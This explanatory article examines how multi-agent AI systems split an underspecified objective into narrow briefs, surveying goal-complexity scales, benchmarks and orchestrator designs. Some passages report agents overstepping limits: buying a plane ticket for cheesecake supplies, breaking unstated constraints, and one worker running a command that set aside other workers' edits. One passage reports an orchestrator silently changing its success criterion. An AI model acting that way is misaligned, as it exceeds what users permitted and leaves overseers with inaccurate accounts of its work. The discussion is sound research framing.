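# Goal complexity and underspecification when multi-agent AI systems split one objective into narrow tasks

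## What do "goal complexity" and "underspecification" measure?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together on one objective. An AI agent is a program, now usually one that runs on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions (such as searching the web, writing files or sending messages) without a person directing each step. Researchers have proposed several properties to measure when comparing agents or judging how much oversight one needs, and two of these concern the goal. Goal complexity is how demanding a goal is, judged by its difficulty, its steps and subgoals, and the trade-offs and constraints it involves. Underspecification is how much an instruction leaves open about the method, the criteria for success, or both.

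In many multi-agent systems, a person or organisation gives a top-level objective to one agent, the orchestrator, which splits it, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses an orchestrator and its sub-agent as its example of hierarchical delegation. Each agent that carries out one part and reports back is a worker, and the instruction it receives, with any context and limits, is its brief. For example, the objective "organise our annual conference" might reach a worker as "list the hotels in Leeds that seat 200 people and cost under £5,000 a day". An assessor can score each agent separately by its own task or abilities (per-member assessment), or score the whole system by the objective it receives and what it does (system-level assessment).

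### How demanding a goal is

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, lists goal complexity as one of four components of how "agentic" a system is. The other three are the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and the ability to work with little human intervention. The paper defines goal complexity by how challenging the goal would be for a human to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A goal may also include target levels of reliability, speed and safety, so by this definition booking a flight within a minute and without error is a more complex goal than booking it eventually.

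Their example compares a system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law with a text classifier that only sorts the same questions into "programming" and "law". The inputs are identical, so the answering system's greater goal complexity comes from what it must do with them.

Difficulty and range often go together, but not always. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, pursues a goal that almost no human can achieve (beating the best players in the world), but its range is one game. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for combining difficulty and range, so it is unclear whether AlphaGo's goal complexity is high or low.

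Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid the problem by treating range as a separate dimension, generality, so that goal complexity describes only the goal. Their other dimensions are autonomy and efficacy, the power to affect an environment. They start from the intuition that turning off a light switch is easier than finding a suitable life partner or setting the right interest rate for a national economy. They also compare a goal to a maze, which gets more complex with the length of the route, the number of choices at each junction, the number of actions that must be performed in parallel, and the size of the maze.

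They suggest several measures of goal complexity. The simplest is plan length, the number of steps a task takes compared with the number a human would need for a comparable task. Plan length is easy to apply but can mislead, since copying out five hundred addresses by hand takes many steps but is not complex. Another measure is the structure of subgoals. In hierarchical planning, an old AI technique, a broad goal breaks down into subgoals, which break down further until each piece is an action the system can carry out. A deeper and wider tree of subgoals means a more complex goal.

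Competing aims also make a goal more complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a search drone that has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards, so doing better on one aim means doing worse on another. Constraints also add complexity, because achieving X without letting Y happen is harder than achieving X alone.

Their two most abstract suggestions come from information theory. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. The other is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the goal state is. If the possible goal states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits.

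Entropy and description length can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone asks for a bookshelf to be organised and is equally likely to want the books arranged by author, genre, size or colour. Four equally likely readings give H = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Adding the words "by author" reduces H to zero but makes the description longer, so the goal becomes simpler on one measure and more complex on the other, at least if one measures the request as worded. If one measures the goal the owner had in mind all along, the description length doesn't change. Anyone using these formulas therefore has to decide first whether to measure the words alone or the resolved goal, which is the words plus every decision that fills in what they left open.

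Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also tie their levels to computational complexity theory, matching the simplest goals to problems solvable in polynomial time and the highest level to undecidable problems. The analogy is loose because complexity classes sort families of problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and planning one particular wedding is a single problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat all of these measures as candidates and say that choosing and validating the metrics still requires significant work.

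What they offer in the meantime is a scale in words. The examples in the table are their own.

| Level | What the agent can do | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, no goal | Pursues nothing, and so does not count as an agent | none |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursues one unified goal by a fairly direct route | A document summariser |
| GC.2, low | Pursues one unified goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
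| GC.3, intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues those fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4, high | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, some of them hard, and has to balance and sequence them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; a Waymo self-driving car |
| GC.5, unbounded | Does all of the above, generates its own goal structures without limit, and interprets underspecified objectives | none |

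Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures the structure of a goal, and difficulty counts for much less than it does for Shavit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, but they place AlphaGo at only GC.2 because all of its play serves the single aim of winning. ChatGPT-3.5 is one level higher, although no one would have expected it to beat a Go professional.

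The scores are also judgement calls. GC.3 is supposed to require breaking a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 there while saying that it lacks the reasoning to break down sufficiently complex requests. They seem to have based the score on its ability to respond sensibly to a range of complicated requests, which sounds more like generality than goal complexity. A one-level difference between two systems is therefore weak evidence.

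No more precise measure has replaced the scale, though. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, reproduces it without GC.0 to grade goal complexity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, includes goal complexity among its entry criteria and illustrates it with the objective "make money". Its practical test is much less demanding than that objective. An agent must accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls (requests from the model to an outside program, such as a search engine) on its own.

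### What an instruction leaves open

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It defines underspecification as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished".

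Chan and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. Its user does not have to say which papers are relevant and, Chan and colleagues add, would not be able to. This closely resembles delegation in principal–agent theory in economics, where a principal tells an agent what to achieve but not how. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of Staufer and colleagues' index, used all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to select 67 systems.

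Taken literally, this definition covers only the unstated method: as Chan and colleagues write, "we might specify a task, but not *how* to solve that task". But an instruction can also leave out what would count as completing the task, which is a different kind of gap. Even the literature review has this second gap, since which papers are relevant is hardly a question of method.

A rough way to tell a choice of method from a success criterion is to ask whether the person would accept the result whichever way the gap was filled. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight". Which shop delivers the flour is a matter of method, and most users wouldn't care. What makes the cake good is a success criterion, and a user who wanted a dense, bitter cake would not accept a sweet, fluffy one. The test isn't perfect, because some choices of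 method break a limit that nobody thought to mention. In another of their hypothetical cases, a user tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user left the method open but didn't state a spending limit.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark study from Scale AI, divides missing information more finely, into four kinds. A goal gap leaves the deliverable or the success criteria unclear, as when "write the summary" doesn't specify the audience or length. A constraint gap leaves out rules, thresholds or methods, as when "book a reasonable flight" doesn't specify a budget. With an input gap, an agent can't tell which file or system to use, and with a context gap, it lacks the background to read the request correctly. These categories don't match the distinction between method and success criteria exactly. For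 instance, *LHAW* classes "list top customers" as a constraint gap, although the correct list depends on whether "top" means revenue or number of orders.

Different kinds of gap have measurably different effects. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, plus six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and manages its tools), three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run got one mark for finishing the task and another for respecting its constraints, including constraints the agent never saw.

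Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points compared with the complete versions. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. Agents with a clear goal and unclear constraints mostly finished the job but broke the rules. The 57.2-point drop overstates how often agents couldn't work out what to do, since some runs paused to request information and Huang and colleagues' set-up never replies. Agents unsurprisingly break rules they haven't been told about, but an assessor who looks only at finished work will notice a gap in the goal and almost entirely miss a gap in the constraints.

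An instruction is underspecified relative to what somebody wanted, so its text alone isn't enough to show whether it is. Pu and colleagues point out that if "find me all users" replaces a request for users aged 18 to 34, the new text is complete and anyone can carry it out, but it's a different task.

Pu and colleagues classify missing information by its effect on agents. They delete a piece of information from a task, run agents on it several times, and compare the end states. If every run fails, the gap is "outcome-critical". If some runs succeed and the end states differ, it is "divergent". If the runs succeed and all end in the same state, it is "benign", meaning that the agents reliably inferred what was missing. When all the runs fail in the same way, a language model judges whether the deletion has simply created a new task. Of 233 altered versions of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical,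 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Those proportions are a poor guide to everyday requests, because the researchers chose to delete information that looked both important and hard to guess. The classification also depends on the agents tested, since a gap that makes one model fail may be benign for a better one.

### Two properties that can occur apart

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale includes underspecified objectives only at GC.5, its top level, alongside generating goal structures without limit. Read strictly, this places any agent that can work out what a vague request means at the top of goal complexity. That can't be right as a general rule, because Staufer and colleagues make handling under-specified instructions an entry requirement for ordinary commercial products. They classify this ability under generality, while Chan and colleagues treat it as a separate characteristic.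 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may have in mind only very open objectives, such as "improve the world", but they don't say so.

Everyday requests show that a goal can be complex without being vague, and vague without being complex.

| | The instruction leaves little open | The instruction leaves much open |
|---|---|---|
| Simple goal | "Turn off the hall light." | "Organise the bookshelf." |
| Complex goal | Cook a six-course dinner for twelve from fixed recipes and a minute-by-minute timetable | "Make money." |

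*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, uses the bookshelf as an example of a request that a good agent should recognise as incomplete, because the owner may want the books sorted by genre or by author. "Book a flight" is another. Neither needs much of a plan once someone supplies the missing details. The dinner takes dozens of steps, and several dishes must be ready in the right order, but the cook has almost nothing left to decide.

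Writing out the full method for the dinner moves part of its complexity from the cook to whoever wrote the timetable, who has already done the balancing and sequencing. The dinner is still complex by plan length, but no longer by trade-offs, because the cook only has to follow the plan. Stating the success criteria in full doesn't simplify a goal like this. The rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning, but they contain no advice on how to win, and winning is as hard as ever. Goal complexity and underspecification are therefore most clearly independent when the success criteria are left open, and less clearly so when the method is.

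The benchmarks rely on the same independence. Pu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both keep a task fixed and vary how much of it they show the agent. On one set of tool-use tasks in Pu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts, 60.5% of the versions missing one piece of information, and 38.7% of those missing two. The size of that fall means little, because they had picked tasks the model could solve and then included many alterations that had already caused agents to fail. The design matters more here, because the work stayed the same while the instruction gave less information. Tomašev and colleagues, listing the task characteristics that matter for delegation, likewise separate complexity from subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Their example of a highly subjective task is "design a compelling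 logo".

In practice, more complex goals probably still tend to be more underspecified, if only because nobody has time to write down everything they want from a new company or a marriage.

### One system at a time

Chan and colleagues define underspecification as something a system can cope with, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity levels likewise describe what an agent can do. But goals and instructions can also be complex or underspecified themselves. An agent capable of GC.4 may be given only GC.1 tasks, and an agent that copes well with vague requests may never receive one. This difference seldom matters for a chatbot with one user, but it matters a good deal when one agent writes the instructions for another that is just as capable.

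Each of the three frameworks describes one system at a time. Shavit and colleagues define the agenticness of "a system", Chan and colleagues define the agency of "a given algorithmic system", and each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four worked profiles covers one product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that an agent could receive direction from another AI system instead of a human. They also ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but only about cases where a developer gives a model new tools or a longer memory. They do not say whether an orchestrator and its twenty workers should get one score or twenty-one, or how the twenty-one scores would relate to the single score.

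Two questions therefore remain open for any layered system. Which agents or people make the decisions that the top-level objective left unspecified? And will an assessor who examines the agents one at a time underestimate the complexity of the goal that the whole system pursues?

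## How does an orchestrator turn an open request into narrow instructions?

An orchestrator splits a request by hierarchical planning, described earlier, and stops when each piece is small enough for a worker. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) wrote in *HTN Planning* that most practical work on AI planning systems in the previous fifteen years had used this technique, called hierarchical task network (HTN) planning.

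### Splitting by rules that a person wrote

An HTN planner carries out a primitive task, such as paying a taxi driver, with a single action. It has to break down a compound task first, using a method, which is a rule for replacing the task with smaller ones. Methods also contain ordering constraints that set which tasks must finish before others can start.

The lecture notes *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018) use the task of travelling from x to y as an example. One method is to walk, and another is to get a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver. A third is to buy a plane ticket, travel to the nearest airport, fly, and travel from the other airport to y. The flying method contains two new travel tasks, and the planner has to choose a method for each, so it might take a taxi to the airport and walk at the other end.

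A task network is a pair (T, ≺), where T is a finite set of tasks and ≺ is a partial order on them, with t₁ ≺ t₂ meaning that t₁ must come before t₂. A method is a pair (c, N), where c is a compound task and N is a task network that may replace it. When the planner applies the method, it removes c, inserts the tasks of N and keeps the old ordering, so whatever had to come before c must now come before every task in N. The planner starts from a network containing only the original task. It has a solution when every remaining task is primitive and the actions can be carried out one after another in some order that respects ≺.

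*Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Ambite, 2003) sets out this procedure as a loop in seven steps. The planner picks a compound task, picks an expansion for it, and replaces the task with that expansion. It then looks for interactions between the tasks in the plan (two of them might need the same cash, for example), chooses a way to handle them, and repeats the process until only primitive tasks are left.

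In *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), Erol, Hendler and Nau presented an HTN algorithm and proved it sound and complete, meaning that it returns only valid plans and can find one if one exists. The guarantee covers only the plans that the methods allow, so if nobody has written a method for going by train, the planner will never return a plan that uses the train.

Because a person writes the methods beforehand, anyone can read them and see every kind of split the planner could make. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree of tasks and the ordering constraints but replaces the library of methods with a language model that invents each split during the run. This makes the system far more flexible, because nobody has to foresee the request. But nobody can inspect the possible splits in advance, and the same request may produce a different split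 next time.

### An invented example: the clinic's booking website

In an invented example, a clinic manager gives a multi-agent system one sentence: "Make our clinic's booking website usable by blind patients." The orchestrator can read the website's code and work on a test copy of the site. It turns the request into 40 briefs, many of which involve a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud.

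```
Make our clinic's booking website usable by blind patients
|
+-- A. Find the faults
|     +-- Try each of the 8 pages with a screen reader     briefs 1-8
|     +-- Book, change and cancel by keyboard alone        briefs 9-11
|     +-- Merge the faults into one list                   brief  12
|
+-- B. Fix the faults (after A)
|     +-- Label the fields on 6 forms                      briefs 13-18
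|     +-- Rebuild the calendar for choosing a date         briefs 19-21
|     +-- Describe the images, in 4 batches                briefs 22-25
|     +-- Make the error messages on 5 forms readable
|         by a screen reader                               briefs 26-30
|
+-- C. Check the fixes (after B)
|     +-- Book, change and cancel with 2 screen readers    briefs 31-36
|     +-- List what is still wrong                         brief  37
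|
+-- D. Finish (after C)
      +-- Publish the new version                          brief  38
      +-- Write an accessibility statement                 brief  39
      +-- Write a guide for reception staff                brief  40
```

An orchestrator can realistically write forty briefs for one request. When Deng and colleagues ran their system on 200 hard web-research questions, it launched an average of 21 workers for each question it got right and 47.5 for each one it got wrong.

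Before the orchestrator can split the request, it has to decide what the request means. Here it took "usable by blind patients" to mean that someone with a screen reader can book, change and cancel an appointment. That's sensible, but many blind people have some sight and would be helped more by larger text and stronger contrast, and no branch of the tree covers those changes. The tree also leaves out the clinic's reminder emails. The orchestrator made these choices before any worker started.

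### Choosing the pieces and knowing when to stop

The orchestrator then proposes subtasks and works out which depend on which. In Deng and colleagues' system, the Planner does this. For each subtask, it fills in a form with a title, a description of up to 1,000 characters, the neighbouring subtasks that must finish first, and a reason for including the subtask. The system checks that the subtasks cover the parent task and that none depend on each other in a circle.

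This coverage check can catch a forgotten step but probably not a questionable interpretation of the request. If the orchestrator takes "blind" to mean "using a screen reader", the four branches of the clinic's tree cover the request completely, so the check would pass.

The dependencies determine which briefs can run at the same time. Briefs 1 to 11 can all start at once because no tester needs another's findings, but brief 12 has to wait for all of them. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also uses declared dependencies to run independent subtasks in parallel.

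Next, the orchestrator decides whether each piece is small enough to hand out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), it tags every subgoal as either atomic or still to be decomposed. An atomic subgoal is a single action, such as taking a mug from a countertop. In software repair, "find and read the relevant function" is still too big, because finding the function and reading it take separate tool calls. A lower-level orchestrator splits each subgoal tagged for decomposition and tags the results in the same way.

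Deng and colleagues stop splitting the task much earlier. Their Planner hands over a task once it amounts to one coherent investigation, which may take a worker dozens of steps. The clinic's briefs fall somewhere in between. How narrow a brief is therefore depends a good deal on where the designers told the orchestrator to stop, as well as on the request.

Splitting needs a depth limit. In the travel example, the method for flying contains further travel tasks, so a planner could keep splitting forever. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* gives a formal version of the problem, in which no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists if methods are unrestricted. The question becomes decidable if no method can lead back to itself. Language-model systems cap the size of the tree. Oota and colleagues allow three levels and four branches at each split, so at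 most 64 pieces, and tell the orchestrator that it doesn't have to use the full depth. In their household tasks, the hierarchical plans averaged 10 to 13 pieces.

Cost can also affect how finely an orchestrator splits a task. At each turn, Cui and colleagues' orchestrator either answers directly or splits the task. During the reinforcement-learning stage of training, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on how much the workers cost, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. Cost therefore mainly affects the choice between splits that would all lead to a correct answer.

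Current models don't seem good at judging when a task needs splitting. Oota and colleagues had three models choose among four planning methods for each task, including splitting it into subgoals. The models' choices led to no more successes than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

### Writing the brief

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, define an agent as four things, written Φ = (I, C, T, M).

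| Part | What it is | In the clinic's brief 3 |
|---|---|---|
| I, instruction | The objective and what counts as success | Find what a screen reader misses on the registration page |
| C, context | The background that the orchestrator selects for this worker | The address of the test site |
| T, tools | The actions the worker can take | A browser and a screen reader, but no file editor |
| M, model | The language model that does the work | A cheap one, as the job is routine |

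Their orchestrator can do only two things: create a worker by filling in the four parts, or finish and return an answer. It never works on the website, file or terminal itself, so it has to delegate that work through a brief.

Three of the clinic's briefs might read as follows.

> **Brief 3.** Open the new-patient registration page on the test site in Firefox, with the NVDA screen reader running. Go through the page using only the Tab key. List every field, button or link that NVDA skips or reads out without a name. Do not change the page.

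> **Brief 14.** In register.html, give each of the nine input fields a label, using the wording in labels.csv. Link each label to its field in the code. Change nothing else.

> **Brief 34.** On the test site, using Safari and the VoiceOver screen reader, book a ten-minute appointment with a nurse for next Tuesday. Do not use the mouse. Stop after fifteen minutes. Report whether you reached the confirmation page and, if not, where you got stuck.

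Two programmers given brief 14 would make almost the same change, and a third person could check it in a minute. The manager's sentence doesn't specify who counts as blind, what counts as usable, which parts of the service are included, or how much the clinic is prepared to spend, so two web agencies might propose very different projects and prices.

The briefs are precise because they contain answers to some of these questions. Brief 34 in effect defines "usable" as reaching the confirmation page within fifteen minutes. Nobody at the clinic chose fifteen minutes, and the worker has no reason to think the number was ever in doubt.

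A worker's tools can also limit what it does. Brief 3 tells the worker not to change the page, but a worker with no file editor couldn't change the page's code anyway. An assessor who reads only the instructions will miss such limits, as well as any background in the context.

Ruan and colleagues tested three versions of their system on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The orchestrator selected the context for each worker in the first version, gave workers no context in the second, and gave them its whole history in the third. The reported averages are 96%, 86% and 84%, but the scores by difficulty level work out to 46, 42 and 42 correct answers, or 92%, 84% and 84%. The version with selected context scored highest either way, though a lead of four questions is small.

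There is stronger evidence that the orchestrator's own ability matters. On the 165 GAIA questions in the test set, a system with Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and worker answered 80.0% correctly. Replacing the orchestrator with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lowered this to 57.0%, and training the small model on about 2,000 examples of orchestration raised it to 68.5%. The workers were the same in all three systems, so testing only the workers would not have revealed these differences.

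### Running the workers, combining results and replanning

In Ruan and colleagues' system, a worker returns a summary, any files it produced, and any error messages. The orchestrator then decides whether it has enough to answer. If not, it writes another brief for the remaining work, up to ten attempts. It never lays out a full tree of subtasks, so it splits the task and replans in the same step.

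In one of their cases, the orchestrator had to find how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. Its first brief suggested the wrong catalogue numbers, and its second told the worker to avoid them. The fifth worker ran out of time but had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. The orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, on the tenth attempt, at a total cost of about $3.

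The question didn't specify what counts as a hand on an animal figure, and the orchestrator gave each worker a clear but different criterion. The first brief ruled out paws and hooves, while the second accepted claws with a hand-like structure. In the reasoning attached to the second brief, the orchestrator mentioned the wrong catalogue numbers and some tool failures, but not the change of definition.

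Ruan and colleagues report that their system, with Gemini 3 Flash throughout, solved 71.6% of tasks on the first try, averaged over three benchmarks, against 49.5% for the best of the four existing agent frameworks they tested. Some of that advantage probably comes from retrying. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, every new worker starts in a fresh environment and has to redo the earlier steps, so a second brief is close to a second attempt at the whole task. The system's lead over the best rival on that benchmark fell from 18.6 points when each system had one try to 5.7 points when each had three.

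Deng and colleagues use a tree of tasks and divide the orchestrator's job between two layers. The Planner maintains the tree, and each task at the bottom goes to a smaller orchestrator, which sends out up to three workers at a time, reads their reports and may send more. In their notation the tree is (V, E_h, E_d), where V is the set of tasks, E_h links each task to its subtasks, and E_d links subtasks to the ones they depend on. A task is ready when everything it depends on has finished. When all of a task's subtasks have finished, the system combines their results into one result for that task, and repeats this up the tree to the original request.

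A subtask can finish without succeeding. If its workers run out of promising approaches, the system marks it as unresolved, and the tasks that depend on it go ahead with the evidence available. In the clinic example, the worker on brief 12 would merge the list of faults even if one tester could not open its page.

Their design is distinctive because the Planner doesn't split a dependent task until the results it depends on have arrived. A sensible orchestrator at the clinic would likewise leave "Fix the faults" whole until the results of brief 12 came back, since nobody knows beforehand how many forms need labels. The tree above shows the tasks after that point.

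Deng and colleagues describe a question about a radio station whose answer depends on identifying an author of a 1993 role-playing supplement. Once the first workers had found the supplement's four authors, the Planner wrote a task to check which of them had published a children's book in 2015. A version of the system that planned the whole task tree at the start had to include a separate search for children's authors who had also worked on role-playing games, and then match the two lists. Both versions found the answer, the first with 15 workers and the second with 20.

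Over 200 questions, with one run each, the full system got 184 right and the version with the fixed tree got 181. Eight questions were answered correctly only by the full system and five only by the fixed-tree version, so the gap could easily be luck. A small gap is also unsurprising, because the Planner used earlier results to split a task on only 57 of the 200 questions, and workers in the fixed-tree version still received earlier findings, even though their tasks didn't change. Waiting to split tasks did save some time, with a median of 25 minutes per question against 30 for the fixed tree.

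If the whole tree fails, the Planner can rebuild it once from the original request, keeping the facts that earlier workers established. It did this on 35 of the 200 questions, and the system then got 27 of those right. Without rebuilding, the system got 179 right in total.

The complete system scored 89.7% on all 1,266 web-research questions in BrowseComp. A system with the same underlying model, in which one main agent splits the work among workers without an explicit tree, scored 87.3%. A single agent scored 73.9%. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from using several agents, and the tree added a little more.

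### Plans and what agents do with them

Agents often depart from an orchestrator's plan. Oota and colleagues had three models write plans for tasks in a simulated household, on websites and in software repair. They gave each plan to a general-purpose agent, which worked one action at a time with the plan in its context. A program counted a plan as followed if every checkable step appeared in the right order, even if the agent also took other actions.

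Agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on the fourth. They kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, one model kept to 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. Some of this decline comes from the measure itself, since a single missed step fails the run and a longer plan has more steps to miss. The percentages are also rough, because two human judges who read 100 of the household runs agreed with each other on only 71.

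Oota and colleagues then had ordinary software, instead of the agent, pass the pieces of a hierarchical plan to workers in order. The share of household tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models, rose from 48% to 84%, and the share in software repair rose from 36% to 44%. They count the plan's structure as preserved in these runs because the software controls the order of the pieces.

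That guarantee doesn't cover what the workers do. Each household worker receives the original task along with its one action, which it is told to treat as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and ignore if something else is needed. It also stops if the overall task is already complete. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 84% of the household tasks but finished every piece of its hierarchical plan in only 37%, so in at least 47% it succeeded with part of the plan undone.

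Ruan and colleagues do something similar. They define a worker as receiving only its instruction and context, but on two of their three benchmarks its prompt also includes the original question for reference.

If the clinic's system worked this way, the worker with brief 14 would receive the nine labels to write, the manager's sentence about blind patients, and permission to do something else if the labels didn't meet the manager's request. It might rewrite the form instead. The text of brief 14 would be as narrow as before, but the worker would pursue a goal much closer to the clinic's whole request.

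## Who decides what the request left open?

A worker that knows why the labels on a form matter can make choices that the orchestrator would otherwise make. A request leaves many such choices open, and all of them are settled by the time the work ends. In a layered system, five things can settle them: rules that people wrote before the run, the orchestrator's split, a worker's own actions, the step that combines the results, and the model's trained habits. The designers largely determine which of these settles the most choices. Depending on the source, a decision may be easy to find afterwards or leave almost no trace.

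### How an open problem gains structure

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) how a vague task acquires detail while someone works on it. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets conditions that include a definite test for any proposed solution and a set of possible states and moves that can be laid out in advance. Designing a house meets neither condition, because at the start there is no definite test of a good house, and nobody could list every material an architect might consider (Simon's own list includes Vermont marble, camel hides and ice).

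The architect starts with what the client has said, perhaps the size of the family and a budget, and works out general specifications such as the floor area. The house then divides into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. The architect remembers further requirements while working on each part. For example, the architect recalls only on reaching the heating system that it should keep the house at 70 degrees and that the temperature outside may fall to −5, though the client mentioned neither number. Simon adds that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to supply the constraints.

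At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-defined problem, although the design as a whole never becomes one. Simon described the problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He saw the same pattern in organisations, and quoted a 1920s account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant described in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The naval constructors drew an approximate hull, and the engineering, ordnance, torpedo and electrical departments helped design the parts that concerned them. About fourteen departments had a say in the final details, and each group of experts had a relatively well-structured task.

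An orchestrator's briefs resemble those departments' tasks. However, the departments held conferences when their requirements clashed and agreed on the compromises that would harm the ship least, while many AI workers never message one another.

Simon also described how the architect tends to neglect the links between parts, so that a later solution can undo an earlier one, and how some requirements never come to mind at all. In the clinic example, larger text and stronger contrast are requirements of this kind. The order of the steps can also settle some choices without anyone consciously making them. An architect who designs the facade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, even if neither ever makes a decision about style.

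Simon concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new methods to handle open-ended problems. But he conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem, and only a fraction into solving it once it is structured. In a layered system, most of the structuring falls to the orchestrator and whoever wrote its instructions.

### Before the run

Some choices are settled before the request arrives. If the clinic already follows the middle level of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, so neither the orchestrator nor a worker has to choose a minimum. Existing automated tests also leave the agents much less to decide, because whoever wrote them has already specified what the software must do.

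Developers also settle choices in standing instructions, which an agent receives at the start of every run. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature in its assistant, Claude, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts workers that search in parallel. Early versions sometimes launched 50 workers for a simple query, so the developers wrote rules about effort into the prompts. Simple fact-finding gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may get two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten workers. Users seldom specify how thorough an answer should be, and with these rules the developers decided much of that in advance.

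*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) shows how such rules come about on a smaller scale. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with four workers on one codebase. One worker ran a command that temporarily set aside every unsaved change in the project while other workers were still editing files. Nothing broke, but Garg added a rule against such commands to the instructions file that Claude Code loads in every session, along with a preference for two to four workers at a time. These rules now apply to tasks he hadn't thought of when he wrote them, and he warns that the preferred number of workers fits the work he was doing and the model he was using at the time.

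These decisions are the easiest to trace because they are in a file that anyone with access can read before the run starts. But the file doesn't show whether the rules reached the agents that needed them. Garg had assumed that workers would follow the "skills" (packaged instructions for a type of work) that were active in the main session, but they do so only if the orchestrator passes the skills on. An assessor who read the clinic's accessibility standard and assumed that all forty workers had followed it could easily be wrong.

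### In the split

The orchestrator settles choices by writing them into briefs, as with the fifteen-minute limit in brief 34. When a brief is vague, the worker makes the choice.

At first, Anthropic's engineers let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The brief hadn't specified which shortage or which aspect of it, so each worker picked one without knowing what the others had picked. Vague briefs also left gaps that no worker covered.

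Anthropic now requires each brief to include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. Each of these moves a choice from the worker to the lead agent. The boundaries matter most for avoiding duplication, and only the lead agent can set them, because only it has access to all the briefs.

This is a company report about its own product, and it doesn't measure how often the vague briefs failed or how much the fuller ones helped. Anthropic reports that the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but that figure covers the whole system. On a separate benchmark, the company found that the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) explained 80% of the variation in performance. The fuller briefs may have contributed a lot or a little.

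Decisions made when the objective is split are better recorded than most, since an assessor can read the task tree and every brief. But the briefs don't show which instructions settled a question the request left open. Any alternatives the orchestrator considered are in its reasoning, which may not be saved. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system truncates its context beyond 200,000 tokens.

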